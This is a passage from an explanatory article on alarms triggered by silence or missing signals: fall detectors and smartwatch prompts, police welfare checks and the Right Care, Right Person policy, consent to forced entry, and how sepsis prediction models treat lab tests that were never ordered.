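A fall also shows up in motion sensor readings, which drop below normal gravity on the way down, jump at impact and then stay nearly flat while the person lies still.

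Apple's fall detection uses both an impact and a missing signal, the wearer's movement. After a hard fall, the watch taps her wrist, sounds an alarm and lets her call emergency services or dismiss the alert. If she is moving, the watch waits for her answer and does not call automatically. If she has been immobile for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown with a sound that gets louder. When the countdown ends, the watch calls emergency services and messages her emergency contacts.

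Movement is a sensible reason not to call automatically, because someone who is moving is probably conscious and can call for help herself. The rule also prevents calls about a footballer who has already got up, and Apple warns that physically active people are more likely to set off the alert. But a woman with a broken hip can move her arms for hours without being able to stand, and the rule leaves her to decide whether to call. Fleming and Brayne found that people in that position usually don't use their alarms. Apple's rule therefore suits a head injury better than a long lie.

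### Staged falls and real ones

Most tests of fall detectors use volunteers who fall on purpose. In *Effectiveness of a Smartwatch App in Detecting Induced Falls* (2022), a researcher pushed 22 healthy, blindfolded adults (median age 24) onto crash mats. The app detected 174 of 226 falls (77 percent) and raised three false alarms.

*Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* (2015) reports a field study in which 16 older people wore a motion sensor for 15,500 hours in daily life. The sensor detected 12 of their 15 falls. That sensitivity of 80 percent is close to the laboratory result, though with so few falls the true figure could be anywhere from 52 to 96 percent. But the sensor also raised 0.049 false alarms per hour of use, or about 760 over the whole study, so only about one alarm in 64 was real. Minor changes to the analysis cut the false alarm rate to 0.025 per hour.

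*Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) tested whether a general AI model could recognise falls in thermal video. According to the paper, older people's real falls are slower and more varied than staged ones, and often happen at night, beside furniture or in bathrooms. The laboratory performers got up within seconds, so the model classified several of their falls as deliberate.

Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, measured how this difference affects wearable fall detectors. They trained six detectors on staged falls and tested them on other staged falls, then on 150 real ones. They also trained the same six on real falls.

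| Detector | Staged falls caught | Real falls caught after staged training | Real falls caught after real training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 99% | 37% | 89% |
| MiniRocket | 99% | 36% | 82% |
| WEASEL | 95% | 24% | 80% |
| Quant | 94% | 48% | 80% |
| MrSQM | 97% | 67% | 68% |
| FallLM | 97% | 67% | 87% |

The researchers built FallLM so that they could read its reasoning, which offers an explanation. After training on staged falls, all the patterns it most strongly associated with falling included an impact above 2.5 times normal gravity. Some real falls produced impacts of only 1.8 to 2.5 times normal gravity, about the same as climbing stairs. A detector trained on volunteers throwing themselves onto mats can miss someone who slides down a wall. Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices*, also found that existing systems struggle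 with soft falls.

Aderinola and colleagues cite an estimate that recording 100 real falls takes about 100,000 days of monitoring, which makes training on them a difficult remedy.

Tests on real falls can overstate a detector's accuracy if researchers first cut out a few seconds around each fall, because the detector doesn't have to find the fall in a longer recording. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, had software scan continuous 20-minute recordings instead. The best detector caught 75 percent of real falls, with 0.35 false alarms an hour. A more sensitive setting raised this to 94 percent, but with 3.41 false alarms an hour.

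At 0.35 false alarms an hour, a wearer would get between five and six over a 16-hour waking day. If a wearer falls once in 1,000 days, the detector would raise about 7,500 false alarms for each fall it caught. The rate is seven times that of the 2015 sensor, perhaps because the recordings cover busy minutes around a fall and few quiet evenings. In a study of people with multiple sclerosis, body sensors and radio beacons around the home did better, catching 92 percent of falls with 0.65 false alarms a day, according to the review *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis*. That study had only 270 seconds of fall data.

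These detectors would need to check with the wearer before calling an emergency line. If wearers cleared 15 of every 16 false alarms, as in Google's study, five or six false alarms a day would lead to one false call every three days. But the wearer would still have to answer several prompts a day, and might soon dismiss them without looking.

### What reaches the call centres

Emergency call centres already complain about automatic calls. EENA, the European Emergency Number Association, says badly designed features such as fall detection are a significant cause of false emergency calls, and in 2025 it urged manufacturers to work with call centres on the design. In the US, *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* (Route Fifty, 2025) cites experts who said Google's loss-of-pulse detection could be a challenge for centres that are already short of staff.

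German figures for false emergency calls are high but mix several causes. Fachverband Leitstellen, the country's association of control centres, says in *Verordnung zur Neufassung der NotrufV und Anpassung des MWV* (2025), a comment on new emergency-call rules, that in places every third emergency call is accidental. Control centres in Bavaria report that over 90 percent of automatic alarms are false, according to Euro Security's *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes*. Some of these false alarms come from cars, and neither source gives a separate figure for fall detection. The Björn Steiger Foundation, a German emergency-care charity, objects to false calls from fall detection but welcomes loss-of-pulse detection, as heise online's *Google Pixel Watch 3 detects cardiac arrest and alerts rescuers* reports. The two positions are compatible because a stopped heart leaves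 far less time to get help than most falls do.

Calls can also go to a monitoring centre first. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* covers 216 older Czech users of such a service, who triggered 4,409 alarms. Only 300 came from automatic fall detection. Staff had to intervene in 16.6 percent of the alarms, and 55.3 percent were accidental, most of them presumably mistaken button presses. If the devices had dialled the emergency number directly, its call handlers would have had to deal with all 4,409 alarms.

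### When silence means sleep

*From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot dog with a built-in check-in prompt. Its software watches through a webcam, listens for speech and adds points for each sign it detects: 0.55 for a fall, 0.50 for a phrase such as "I cannot get up", 0.35 for lying down and 0.25 for closed eyes. When there is cause for concern, the robot stops, turns its light yellow and asks, "Are you okay?" The person has 60 seconds to reply. The limit drops to 40 seconds at 0.70 points and to 20 seconds at 0.90. A fall followed by lying down is enough to reach 0.90. New evidence can shorten the deadline but never extend it.

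Either lying down or closing the eyes for five seconds starts the 60-second check, and a person asleep on the sofa does both. If she sleeps through the question, the robot sounds an alarm a minute later and, if she has set that up, alerts her contacts. If she naps in view of the camera once a day and sleeps through half the checks, she would set off about 180 false alarms a year. If she has one real emergency every five years, that is about 900 false alarms per emergency.

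Meng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest taking account of the time of day and whether the person is on a bed or sofa, and repeating the question before raising the alarm. They tested the system in 105 automated trials and 25 trials in which one researcher acted out falls by lying down and closing their eyes. The timing worked as designed, but they ran no trials of ordinary napping or sitting down.

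Other people miss the prompt while awake. Someone who has taken out her hearing aids may not hear the robot's question, and someone with nerve damage in the wrist may not feel a watch vibrate. Google has not tested its feature on people with peripheral nerve conditions or cognitive impairment, though people with severe cognitive impairment are especially likely to lie on the floor for a long time after a fall and may need the prompt most. A confused wearer may ignore the question when she is well, or tap the screen to stop the noise when she is hurt. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a review, includes a device with 100 percent accuracy, but the device was tested on 35 staged falls among seven participants. A prompt also cannot help if the watch is on its charger.

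### Saying "I'm OK" from the floor

A mistaken "I'm OK" can be more dangerous than no reply because it ends the alarm. Meng and colleagues cite research that found many owners of alarm pendants do not press them in an emergency because they don't want to burden others. Some of these people would presumably also tap "I'm OK" even when they needed help.

When a person who has fallen answers "okay", the robot dog's software deletes its record of the fall and ignores that they are lying down until they get up. A woman with a broken hip who says "okay" out of embarrassment could lie there all night without the robot asking again. Only a new sign, such as another fall, a distress phrase or closed eyes, would restart the check, and the camera may not be able to see her face.

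### Designing the prompt

| System | Time to reply | What counts as a reply | Who is alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, lost pulse | 15 seconds, then 20 with a loud sound | Movement, a pulse or a tap at first, then only a tap | Emergency services |
| Apple, hard fall | About a minute of stillness, then 30 seconds | Movement or a tap at first, then a tap | Emergency services and contacts |
| Stride, fall | 20 seconds | Pressing a button | The company's monitoring team |
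| Robot dog | 20 to 60 seconds | "Okay" or a button | People nearby and chosen contacts |

The timings for Stride, a British telecare company, come from its customer help page *The automatic fall detection on my watch is too sensitive*.

The right length for the wait depends on how fast the harm grows. If the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7 to 10 percent a minute, Google's 35-second wait reduces it by 4 to 6 percent. Waiting another minute would lead to about one more death a year among a million wearers, on the assumptions above. That could be justified only if it prevented a great many of the 46,000 false calls, and the studies don't include an estimate of how many it would prevent.

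Most falls leave more time to wait for an answer than a loss of pulse does. In the earlier example, an hour's delay was as bad as 20 needless phone calls, so when the emergency is real, five more minutes of delay does as much harm as about 1.7 needless calls. If only one alarm in 64 is real, as in the 2015 field study, waiting the extra five minutes is worthwhile if it clears just 3 percent of the false alarms. This estimate assumes that harm builds up steadily, which is wrong for a wearer who is unconscious or bleeding. Apple's rule partly allows for this, since the watch calls within about a minute and a half if the wearer is still. A wearer who is moving currently gets no automatic call, but could get a second prompt after five minutes.

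The louder the alert, the more strongly a lack of response suggests that the wearer is unconscious. A sleeping person and an unconscious one will both miss a gentle vibration, but a loud alarm wakes most sleepers. Google's and Apple's alerts both start quietly enough not to disturb a wearer who is awake, then become harder to ignore. The noise can also bring somebody from the next room. Apple's watch plays its recorded message to emergency services aloud, whereas people near Google's watch cannot hear the message and may not realise that a call is in progress.

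The best reply is one that a well person can give easily and a person in the suspected emergency cannot give. For a stopped heart, a deliberate turn of the wrist is enough. After a fall, neither movement nor a tap rules out a broken hip, but walking across the room almost does. A watch could therefore accept "I'm OK" and then wait for steps. If it counted none in the next 15 minutes, it could ask, "Are you off the floor?" A woman resting in an armchair could say yes at once. A woman still on the floor and afraid of hospital might also say yes, but she would have to lie, which is probably harder than tapping a button to stop a noise.

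## Sending someone: relatives, neighbours and police welfare checks

If a person answers neither a prompt nor a phone call, somebody has to go and look. *AI打开养老新世界* (林 and 乐, 2026) describes a case in Wuxi, in eastern China. At 1:10 a.m. on 16 February 2026, a radar monitor in an old woman's home raised an alert because she had left her bed. An operator responded within three seconds, saw that nobody was near the device, and rang her three times without an answer. At 1:15 the operator rang her family, who went to her home and called back at 1:26 to say that she had slipped in the living room and had grazes. The operator called an ambulance at 1:29, and she was in a stable condition by the next day.

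The operator spent five of those 19 minutes ringing a woman who could not reach the phone. The second and third unanswered calls were weak evidence that she had fallen, but they allowed time for her to return if she had only gone to the toilet, as most people do when they leave their bed at one in the morning. If operators rang the family after every bed exit, relatives would soon stop answering.

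After 1:15, the response depended on relatives who woke up, lived nearby and could get in. If her family had lived four hours away, the operator would have needed someone else to send. 林 and 乐 don't report how often the service wakes families needlessly.

### Telephone reassurance programmes

Many American police forces and sheriffs run *telephone reassurance programmes*, in which a computer rings older people every day and staff follow up on a written schedule if they don't answer. In North Carolina, Wake County's *Well Check Program* rings at 9:00 with a recorded message from the sheriff, and the person presses 1 if she is well. If she doesn't answer, the computer tries again at 9:05 and 9:10. If she misses all three calls, staff phone a contact she has chosen, and if nobody has heard from her, a deputy goes to her home.

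Other forces wait longer or change the order. BG Independent Media's *Sheriff’s office checks on seniors with ‘Are You OK’ calls* describes an Ohio sheriff's office that leaves 15 minutes between its three calls, so relatives hear nothing for half an hour. Under the Boylston Police Department's *Are You Okay Program*, in Massachusetts, an officer goes to the door before anyone phones the contacts or a key holder. That gets somebody to the house sooner, but a daughter who knows her mother is at the hairdresser could have saved the officer the trip. A force can do both at once, with a colleague ringing the daughter while the officer drives.

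About 200 people belong to a programme that has run in New Castle County, Delaware, since 1995, and most get a call every day. Staff send an officer eight to ten times a month, often after ringing local hospitals, and usually find that the person is fine, according to WHYY's *‘I’ll be with you for the rest of my life’*. That is roughly one visit for every 600 to 750 calls, or one per member every two years, which a service can sustain. The figures don't include how many visits were rescues. Age in Place reports that about 104 of the more than 1,600 people who had enrolled in a Massachusetts programme since 2001 were "rescued or assisted", but "assisted" may cover very minor help.

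The rescues in Delaware also show how long people can go without help when a service checks only once a day. Officers found an 87-year-old woman who had been stuck in a chair on her porch since the previous afternoon, as the temperature fell to about 40 degrees Fahrenheit (4°C). A 74-year-old man had spent 19 hours on the floor of a garage hotter than 90 degrees (32°C). Someone who collapses an hour after the morning call waits 23 hours for the next one. A second call in the evening would halve the average wait. Catawba County's *“Are You Okay?” Program Application Form Instructions*, from North Carolina, allow people to choose more than one call a day.

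### Overdue aircraft

Air traffic controllers face the same problem when an aircraft goes silent. They follow a three-phase schedule from Annex 11 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules, and each phase has its own code word. The table follows the US version in *Chapter 3. Emergency Services*, from a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) manual.

| Phase | Silence that starts it | Other grounds |
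|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (INCERFA) | 30 minutes without an expected message, or 30 minutes past the estimated arrival time | None |
| Alert (ALERFA) | Further calls and enquiries bring no news, or an aircraft with clearance to land has not landed five minutes after it should have and does not answer | A fault that is unlikely to force a landing, or a hijacking |
| Distress (DETRESFA) | Wider enquiries also fail, and the aircraft is probably in distress | Fuel has run out or is too low to reach safety, or a forced landing is likely |

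For a missed message, the 30 minutes start when the message was due or when the controller first tried and failed to reach the aircraft, whichever is earlier. If a pilot is due to report at 10:00 but doesn't answer a call at 9:50, the uncertainty phase begins at 10:20.

Controllers notify the rescue coordination centre in the uncertainty phase, when the most likely explanation is still a radio fault or a late departure, so that it can prepare while they make enquiries. They must also tell the centre when the emergency is over. The FAA's *Section 3. Overdue Aircraft* instructs controllers to act at once, without waiting the full 30 minutes, if they have reason to believe an aircraft is overdue.

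Two features of the aviation procedure would carry over well to someone who isn't answering at home. Moving to a higher phase requires wider enquiries, which avoids ringing the same phone again and again. The deadline also depends on what the person was doing. Thirty minutes of silence is tolerable in mid-flight, but a pilot with clearance to land should be on the ground within minutes. Likewise, a woman who tells her daughter that she is getting into the bath and will ring back in 15 minutes has set a much tighter deadline than her usual routine does. A medicine that she can't safely miss also sets a limit, as fuel does for an aircraft.

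The comparison with aviation is limited because aircraft file flight plans and pilots have no right to ignore the control tower. SKYbrary's *Alerting Service*, an aviation reference page, also sets out which unit is responsible when an aircraft crosses from one control area to another. Often no such unit exists for a person on the ground who goes silent. One example appears in *7. Other deaths following police contact*, figures from the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog for England and Wales. An automated call reported a car crash near the border between two police forces. The force that received the call rang back, got no answer and passed the incident to the other force, which rang twice more without an answer and closed the log. The next morning a caller reported a car in a hedge, and the driver was dead.

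When nobody answered the call after the crash alert, the call handlers should have thought it more likely that somebody was hurt, but they may have been used to false alerts. In another case from the same year, an iPhone and a car's built-in system both reported a crash and gave its location. Officers searched the area twice and saw nothing. Two days after the first alert, the ambulance service reported a car on its roof in a field, with the driver dead. Neither account shows whether a quicker search would have saved the driver.

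### How many checks, and what they find

A *welfare check* is a visit, often by police, to find out whether someone who cannot be reached is safe. It is among the most common reasons for sending an officer in the US. Arnold Ventures' *Dialing the Black Box* reports that welfare checks were the most frequent type of incident in four of the five places where Vera Institute of Justice researchers examined emergency call data: Camden County in New Jersey, Tucson, New Orleans, Seattle and Detroit. The US has no national count because more than 6,000 local services handle about 240 million calls a year, and each keeps its own records.

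In England, Greater Manchester Police's *Freedom of Information Request Reference No* (2026) reports 91,670 "concern for welfare" calls in 2025, of which officers attended 37,572. The category is broad and includes calls about people who are drunk, suicidal or threatened by a partner, so the figures don't show how many callers were worried because somebody had stopped answering.

Neither country appears to have national statistics on what share of checks find the person well, ill, dead or away from home. Greater Manchester Police do not hold "success rates" for their welfare calls. Pearce and Simpson (2022), in *The role of police in conducting wellness checks*, examined all 1,114 checks that one police agency in western Canada made in 2020 and found police records difficult to use for questions like these.

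The closest American figures come from Albuquerque, New Mexico, where unarmed teams answer many calls that once went to police. Between July and September 2025, they found nobody on 29.4 percent of responses and took someone to a service provider on about 6.5 percent, according to Albuquerque Community Safety's *FY26 Q1 Report* (2025). In an earlier quarter, they used a lifesaving technique on 0.02 percent of night-shift responses, according to the department's *Quarterly Report*. These figures are weak evidence about people who stop responding at home, because the teams' most common call is about somebody living on the street, who may have walked away before they arrived. A person who needs urgent medical help would also normally get an ambulance instead.

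Response times vary just as much. In the 2025 figures, Albuquerque's teams set out for the most urgent calls in under 23 minutes and took an average of 19 minutes to arrive. It is unclear whether the two times should be added together. Requests through the city's non-emergency line took an average of 28 hours to close.

The evidence on British police is mostly individual cases. The IOPC's *Response to safe and well check request* describes one from March 2018, when West Mercia officers went to a woman's building at 4:50pm and could not get into the block. The next day they used access codes from the caller, knocked, got no answer and recorded that all appeared to be in order. On the third day, nearly 44 hours after the first visit, they forced the door and found her dead. If officers visit because someone isn't answering, an unanswered knock doesn't show that all is in order, since they have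 checked only the door and the hallway.

A check can also reach the wrong person. The IOPC's *Woman found dead after welfare checks* describes how, in January 2018, police community support officers in North Yorkshire went to the wrong address and checked on a neighbour with the same first name as the woman they were looking for. Officers discovered the mistake on a later visit, forced entry to the right house and found the woman dead. The investigation found no evidence that police had caused her death. Still, a mistaken report that someone is fine is worse than no visit, because it ends the search. Asking for a full name and date of birth would have prevented the mistake.

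When a late welfare check finds someone dead, the delay may not have caused the death. In New Zealand, police checked on a person more than 24 hours after the request and found them dead, but a review concluded that the person had probably died before the call, according to IPCA (2020), the country's police conduct authority.

### Injury, arrest and death

The IOPC's 2025/26 figures cover 63 deaths during or after police contact, excluding categories such as shootings and deaths in custody. In 51 of them, somebody had raised a concern about the person's welfare. Officers had used force on four of the 51, though the IOPC notes that force did not necessarily contribute to a death. The total includes only deaths that the IOPC chose to investigate independently, so dividing it by the number of checks would not show how risky a check is. The people who died were mostly unlike the old woman on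 the floor. Their average age was 38, only six were over 60, and most cases involved drugs, drink or mental illness.

Police in the United States shot an average of 1,769 people a year between 2015 and 2020, and 55 percent of them died, according to *National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police* (2024). Shootings during well-being checks were among the most likely to be fatal, but this does not show how often a check leads to a shooting.

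If only 1 percent of the 240 million emergency calls led to a welfare check, there would be 2.4 million checks a year. Even if all of the roughly 970 people who died each year had been shot during one, which is far from the truth, that would be one death in about 2,500 checks. The real average must be many times lower, but the risk differs greatly between people. *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* identifies 2,454 people shot over the same six years in encounters that involved mental illness or drug use. Of these, 81 percent had threatened violence against others, 10 percent had shown only signs of harming themselves and 5 percent had shown no symptoms. A clinician was present in 1 percent of the cases.

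Lesser injuries are harder to count. MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* (2025) reports on a two-year investigation that identified thousands of incidents in which American police used Tasers, batons and other non-lethal force on people in a mental health crisis, but not all of these were welfare checks. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Understanding Police Enforcement 911 Analysis Summary* reports lower odds of arrest for mental health and non-criminal calls than for violent crime in Camden County and Tucson, but gives no separate rate for welfare checks.

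### Right Care, Right Person

Police in Humberside, in northern England, began turning down calls that they thought health or social services should answer. Their approach, Right Care, Right Person, became national policy in 2023. It covers welfare concerns, patients who walk out of hospital and patients absent from mental health care without leave, according to the College of Policing's *Brief to officers attending coroner’s court* (2025). In Greater Manchester, police will normally attend a welfare call about an adult only if there is a real and immediate risk to life or a risk of serious harm, though a call handler can send officers to any call. Each chief constable decides how much of the policy to adopt, as the policing minister Sarah Jones confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026).

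Two police forces have published figures that allow a comparison. Suffolk's figures, which include mental health calls, are in *PCC thanks partners as Right Care Right Person continues to deliver*, a statement from the county's police and crime commissioner.

| Force and period | Calls | Attended | Share attended | Not attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Manchester, 2024 | 129,148 | 65,817 | 51% | 63,331 |
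| Greater Manchester, 2025 | 91,670 | 37,572 | 41% | 54,098 |
| Suffolk, October 2022 to September 2023 | 19,415 | 10,286 | 53% | 9,129 |
| Suffolk, October 2023 to September 2024 | 14,796 | 6,134 | 41% | 8,662 |

The number of visits in Suffolk fell by 40 percent. The 12 percent drop in attendance given in the Suffolk statement is a fall in percentage points. In Greater Manchester, visits fell by 43 percent. The policy there began in September 2024, so the 2024 figures already include some of its effect.

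Police in both areas also turned down fewer calls than before, because they recorded far fewer calls overall. Some callers probably went to an ambulance service or a council instead. Others may have given up, and call handlers may have filed similar calls under another heading. Suffolk's commissioner thinks the figures mean that the remaining calls are more appropriate for police. That may be true, but the figures would look the same if worried relatives had stopped ringing.

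The policy saves police time, though the amount is uncertain. Greater Manchester Police claim it has saved more than 157,000 officer hours since its launch, an average of about 6,000 a month. But the reply is dated 19 months after the launch, which would make the average more than 8,000 a month, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

Nobody has measured what happened to the people police no longer visit. The government's study, Home Office and DHSC's *Evaluating the implementation of Right Care, Right Person* (2024), found that police spent less time on health incidents and that health and social care services lacked capacity. It examined how services carried out the policy and did not compare deaths or injuries before and after. Community Care's *AMHPs voice safety concerns over police withdrawal from mental health incidents* reports that mental health professionals told the evaluators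 they feared for their safety, and that in some areas they now visit in pairs when they have the staff. In Humberside, *Report on small scale evaluation of RCRP in Humber* notes that police reported the hours they saved before anyone had evaluated the effect on patients. Welsh forces also report less welfare demand, but NHS Wales Performance and Improvement's *An update on Right Care Right Person* acknowledges that they have incomplete data from their partner agencies.

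The evidence of harm comes from coroners, who must write to an organisation when an inquest reveals a risk of further deaths. In 2025 Rebecca Sutton, a coroner in north-east England, wrote about Sophie Cotton, whose door police had once broken down to save her life. At 16:44 a relative told police there was a real and immediate risk to her life, but the call handler followed the policy and refused to send anyone. Shortly afterwards her family forced their way in and found her dead, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Sophie Cotton*. The call handler had advised contacting mental health services, but their crisis team has no power to enter a locked home. At 16:57 a third caller, the second professional to ring, also could not get police to agree to attend. A supervisor can review a refusal, but Sutton noted that the review takes time, in concerns reprinted by Patient Safety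 Learning.

Locked doors recur in these letters. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Lisa Taylor-Penny* records a coroner's warning after her death that call handlers might be using the policy as "tramlines not guidelines", even when other professionals said they needed police to get in. Katie Overd's relatives would have hired a locksmith at 20:31 had they known about the policy. Instead they waited for an ambulance crew, who would have had to ask the fire service to open the door. The coroner found no evidence that a locksmith would have saved her, but objected to a decision not to publicise the policy, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Katie Overd*. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Paul Alexander* (2025) reports that the ambulance service's lead on the policy said the gap between police and ambulance was not an isolated example.

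A handful of letters can't show whether the policy leads to more deaths overall, since coroners write only when something has gone wrong and don't hear about the visits that police were free to make elsewhere. But the letters do show that the failure happens when each service has a reason to think another will open the door. Calling the police is therefore an unreliable last step for an alarm in England or Wales, and it matters more than it did in 2022 that somebody holds a key and will use it.

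### Rescue or the right to be left alone

People who favour going in argue that silence is not a refusal. Someone lying unconscious behind a locked door cannot ask for help or decline it, and anyone who leaves her there to protect her privacy is respecting a choice she may never have made. Most of the people San Francisco's paramedics found helpless or dead at home were alive. Delaware police found a 94-year-old man on his porch, where he had fallen around midnight, and he later left them a voicemail thanking them for saving his life. A mistaken visit can be put right with an apology and perhaps a new lock, but a mistaken decision to stay away can't.

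The best argument against sending someone is that most checks in programmes like Delaware's find the person well, so most of the intrusion falls on people who needed nothing. Some of them would have chosen the risk. Steven Blum monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away with an AI device that listens to everything in the house. *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (Rowlands, 2026) quotes a friend who told Blum, "When I'm old, I'd like the right to fall down." People who dread a visit may also leave the pendant in a drawer, which makes them less safe.

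Intrusion is worse where people have little power to object. In American supportive housing, which combines homes and services for formerly homeless people, staff often let themselves in when nobody has seen a tenant for about a week. Focus group participants in *Understanding overdose risk and response in permanent supportive housing* thought these checks were as likely to find a tenant dead of an overdose as to prevent the death. An overdose kills in far less than a week, so tenants give up privacy for a check that usually comes too late. This can justify either more frequent checks, which would be more intrusive, or none.

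The person who comes to the door matters too. In Seattle, residents complained after an officer searched their home, believing that one of them might be dead inside. The Seattle Office of Police Accountability found the search within policy but conceded that it was "not the clearest fact pattern" (*Closed Case Summary*, 2024). Whitehead, a civil-liberties commentator, cites a count of American police killings of mentally distraught people. In 45 of the cases, somebody had called police to help the person get medical treatment, or the person had already tried and failed to get it.

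Both sides have a point, but about different people. For a frail woman of 90 with no history of crisis, the danger from an armed officer is very small, and lying on the floor for hours is the larger threat. For a man in a mental health crisis who is frightened of police, the visit can be the greatest danger he faces that night. Much of the dispute is about sending police to both. A neighbour with a key could help the woman with little intrusion, and an unarmed team could go to the man. Albuquerque's unarmed teams called police for help on fewer than 1 percent of responses, although dispatchers choose calls that look safe for them. The argument for going in is weak when the person understands the risk and wants nobody to come.

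### What consent can settle

A person can settle much of this while she is well. On Catawba County's enrolment form, she lists who should get the first call, where she keeps a key, which hospital she prefers and whether her dog is dangerous. She must report a planned absence at least a day ahead. Before a witness, she also signs a statement that either authorises officers to enter her home, by force if necessary, when they cannot reach her by telephone, or withholds that permission. She could also set separate waiting times for a call, a visit and forced entry.

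Not every programme lets members choose whether to accept forced entry. The Yuma County Sheriff's Office's *Are You Ok?*, in Arizona, requires every member to accept it and to name two nearby people with keys. Deputies then know they may force entry, but anyone who wants the daily call and won't agree to that is excluded. In Florida, the City of Niceville's *Are You OK RUOK Program* lets members leave a key at the police station, which removes most of the need to choose.

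A signed refusal leaves open what a deputy should do after looking through the window and seeing the woman on the floor, because she may have changed her mind or be unable to say so. Seattle's policy allows a search without consent when there is an imminent threat of serious injury and a specific person needs immediate help. A form could ask about that case directly, since someone who refuses forced entry over a missed call may still want it if she can be seen lying on the floor.

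Permission also doesn't oblige anybody to come. Even if a woman in Manchester has given written permission, police can still decide that her missed call falls below their threshold for attending.

Dementia makes earlier consent harder to rely on. Suppose a woman authorises entry at 75 but at 82, confused and frightened, shouts at the deputy to get out. Her signature is evidence of what she wanted when she understood the question, but her fear is still real. Blum's essay also raises doubt about whether an 86-year-old can grasp what he is agreeing to when the device is an AI that records his coughs and conversations. Enrolment in Guangzhou's water and electricity alerts is voluntary, but China still has no clear rules on who may exercise data rights for an old person who has lost capacity, the health-law scholar 邓勇 told 林 and 乐. Families can reduce the problem by renewing consent every year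 and by asking their relative, while she can still choose, to name the person who will decide for her later and the visitor she would least mind seeing.

Consent is least useful when the contact is the danger. Sixteen of the 51 deaths in the IOPC's welfare category were domestic-related. Fifteen of the dead were women, and police were treating ten of the deaths as murder. Under a schedule like Wake County's, a contact who says "I spoke to her this morning, she's fine" ends the alarm. An abusive husband or son could give that answer, and he may also have filled in the form. Catawba County's advice to list neighbours, or people at a different address, helps a little. It would be safer to close an alarm only when the person has answered for herself or somebody outside the household has seen her.

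Even a member's own answer can mislead if someone who threatens her is standing beside her. Pressing 1 for "I'm OK" shows only that someone pressed the key. A programme could privately agree with each member on a second digit that sends help but sounds the same as "I'm OK" to anyone listening.

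## Sepsis alerts: tests never ordered and alarms ignored

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Patients do better the sooner they get antibiotics, but early sepsis can look like an ordinary infection. The people who can help are already in the hospital, so an alarm only has to send them to the right bed.

Many American hospitals watch for sepsis with software from Epic, which also supplies their electronic records. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, based on data such as age, vital signs, blood results, diagnoses and medication. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic released a second version in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction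 Model*).

These models mostly react to measured values rather than missing signals. A fast heart rate can raise the score, as can a high level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. But a missing measurement also affects the score, whether a doctor judged the test unnecessary or nobody thought to order it. Epic's scores are unreliable in the first hour until a blood count comes back.

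### Tests that nobody ordered

Lam, Boussina and colleagues, in *The impact of laboratory data missingness on sepsis diagnosis timeliness*, studied 5,985 adults with sepsis at two hospitals in San Diego. They compared when doctors first suspected sepsis, based on orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, with when the record first showed organ failure. In 49 percent of emergency department patients, the record showed organ failure only after doctors suspected sepsis. The figure was 31 percent on the wards and 14 percent in intensive care, where staff test more often. The median gap was 1.7 hours in the emergency department and 6.8 hours on the wards.

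Patients whose organ failure appeared late also had fewer test results. In the emergency department, they were missing an average of 4.2 of the five relevant blood tests in the six hours before doctors suspected sepsis, compared with 2.8 for the other patients. Earlier tests might have revealed the organ failure sooner. Lam and colleagues cite evidence that each hour's delay in giving antibiotics raises the odds of death by 4 to 7 percent.

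The study cannot show that the organs had already failed before anybody tested them. Doctors also tend to order cultures and organ tests together, which would make organ failure appear to follow suspicion even if nobody had been slow. Several of the researchers founded or work for a company that sells sepsis software, and they plan an AI system that would order tests for high-risk patients before a doctor suspects anything.

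### Filling in the gaps

Many prediction models need a number in every field, so their designers fill the gaps with estimates, which is called *imputation*. They can also add a *missingness indicator*, a yes-or-no field that records whether a result exists. Suppose three patients arrive at a hospital where the average measured lactate is 2.4 and a typical healthy value is 1.0.

| Patient | True lactate | Average filled in | Healthy value filled in | Result exists? |
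|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms A has a sprained wrist, and the doctor sees no need for a test | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | No |
| Mr B has a fever, and the doctor orders a test | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | Yes |
| Mr C is confused and breathing fast, and nobody has examined him | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | No |

Filling in the average makes Ms A look ill, because doctors mostly measure lactate in people they are worried about. Filling in the healthy value is right for her but badly wrong for Mr C. The indicator adds no false number, but it has the same value for both of them.

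The second Epic model doesn't need a missing lactate value to be filled in. It consists of many decision trees, and such models usually learn in training which branch a patient with no result should take. If most untested patients in the training data were well, Mr C goes down the branch for well patients.

For most patients that assumption is correct. Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Informative Presence*, tested a Korean model that predicts death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within six hours. Of 6,039 hospital stays, 217 ended in one of these events. Lactate results were missing for 83 percent of the patients who stayed well but only 7 percent of those who deteriorated. Seventeen percent of patients with a lactate result deteriorated, compared with 0.3 percent of those without one.

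Part of that gap comes from the mix of patients. Nearly two thirds of the stays were in obstetrics and gynaecology, where only ten of 3,862 patients deteriorated and doctors presumably had little reason to measure lactate.

When a test result is missing, the model normally carries forward the last known result or, if there is none, fills in a healthy value. This gave an AUROC of 0.918. The *AUROC*, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers replaced the healthy values with random ones close to the group average, the AUROC fell to 0.88. A more elaborate method, which estimates each missing value from the patient's other data, lowered it to 0.827.

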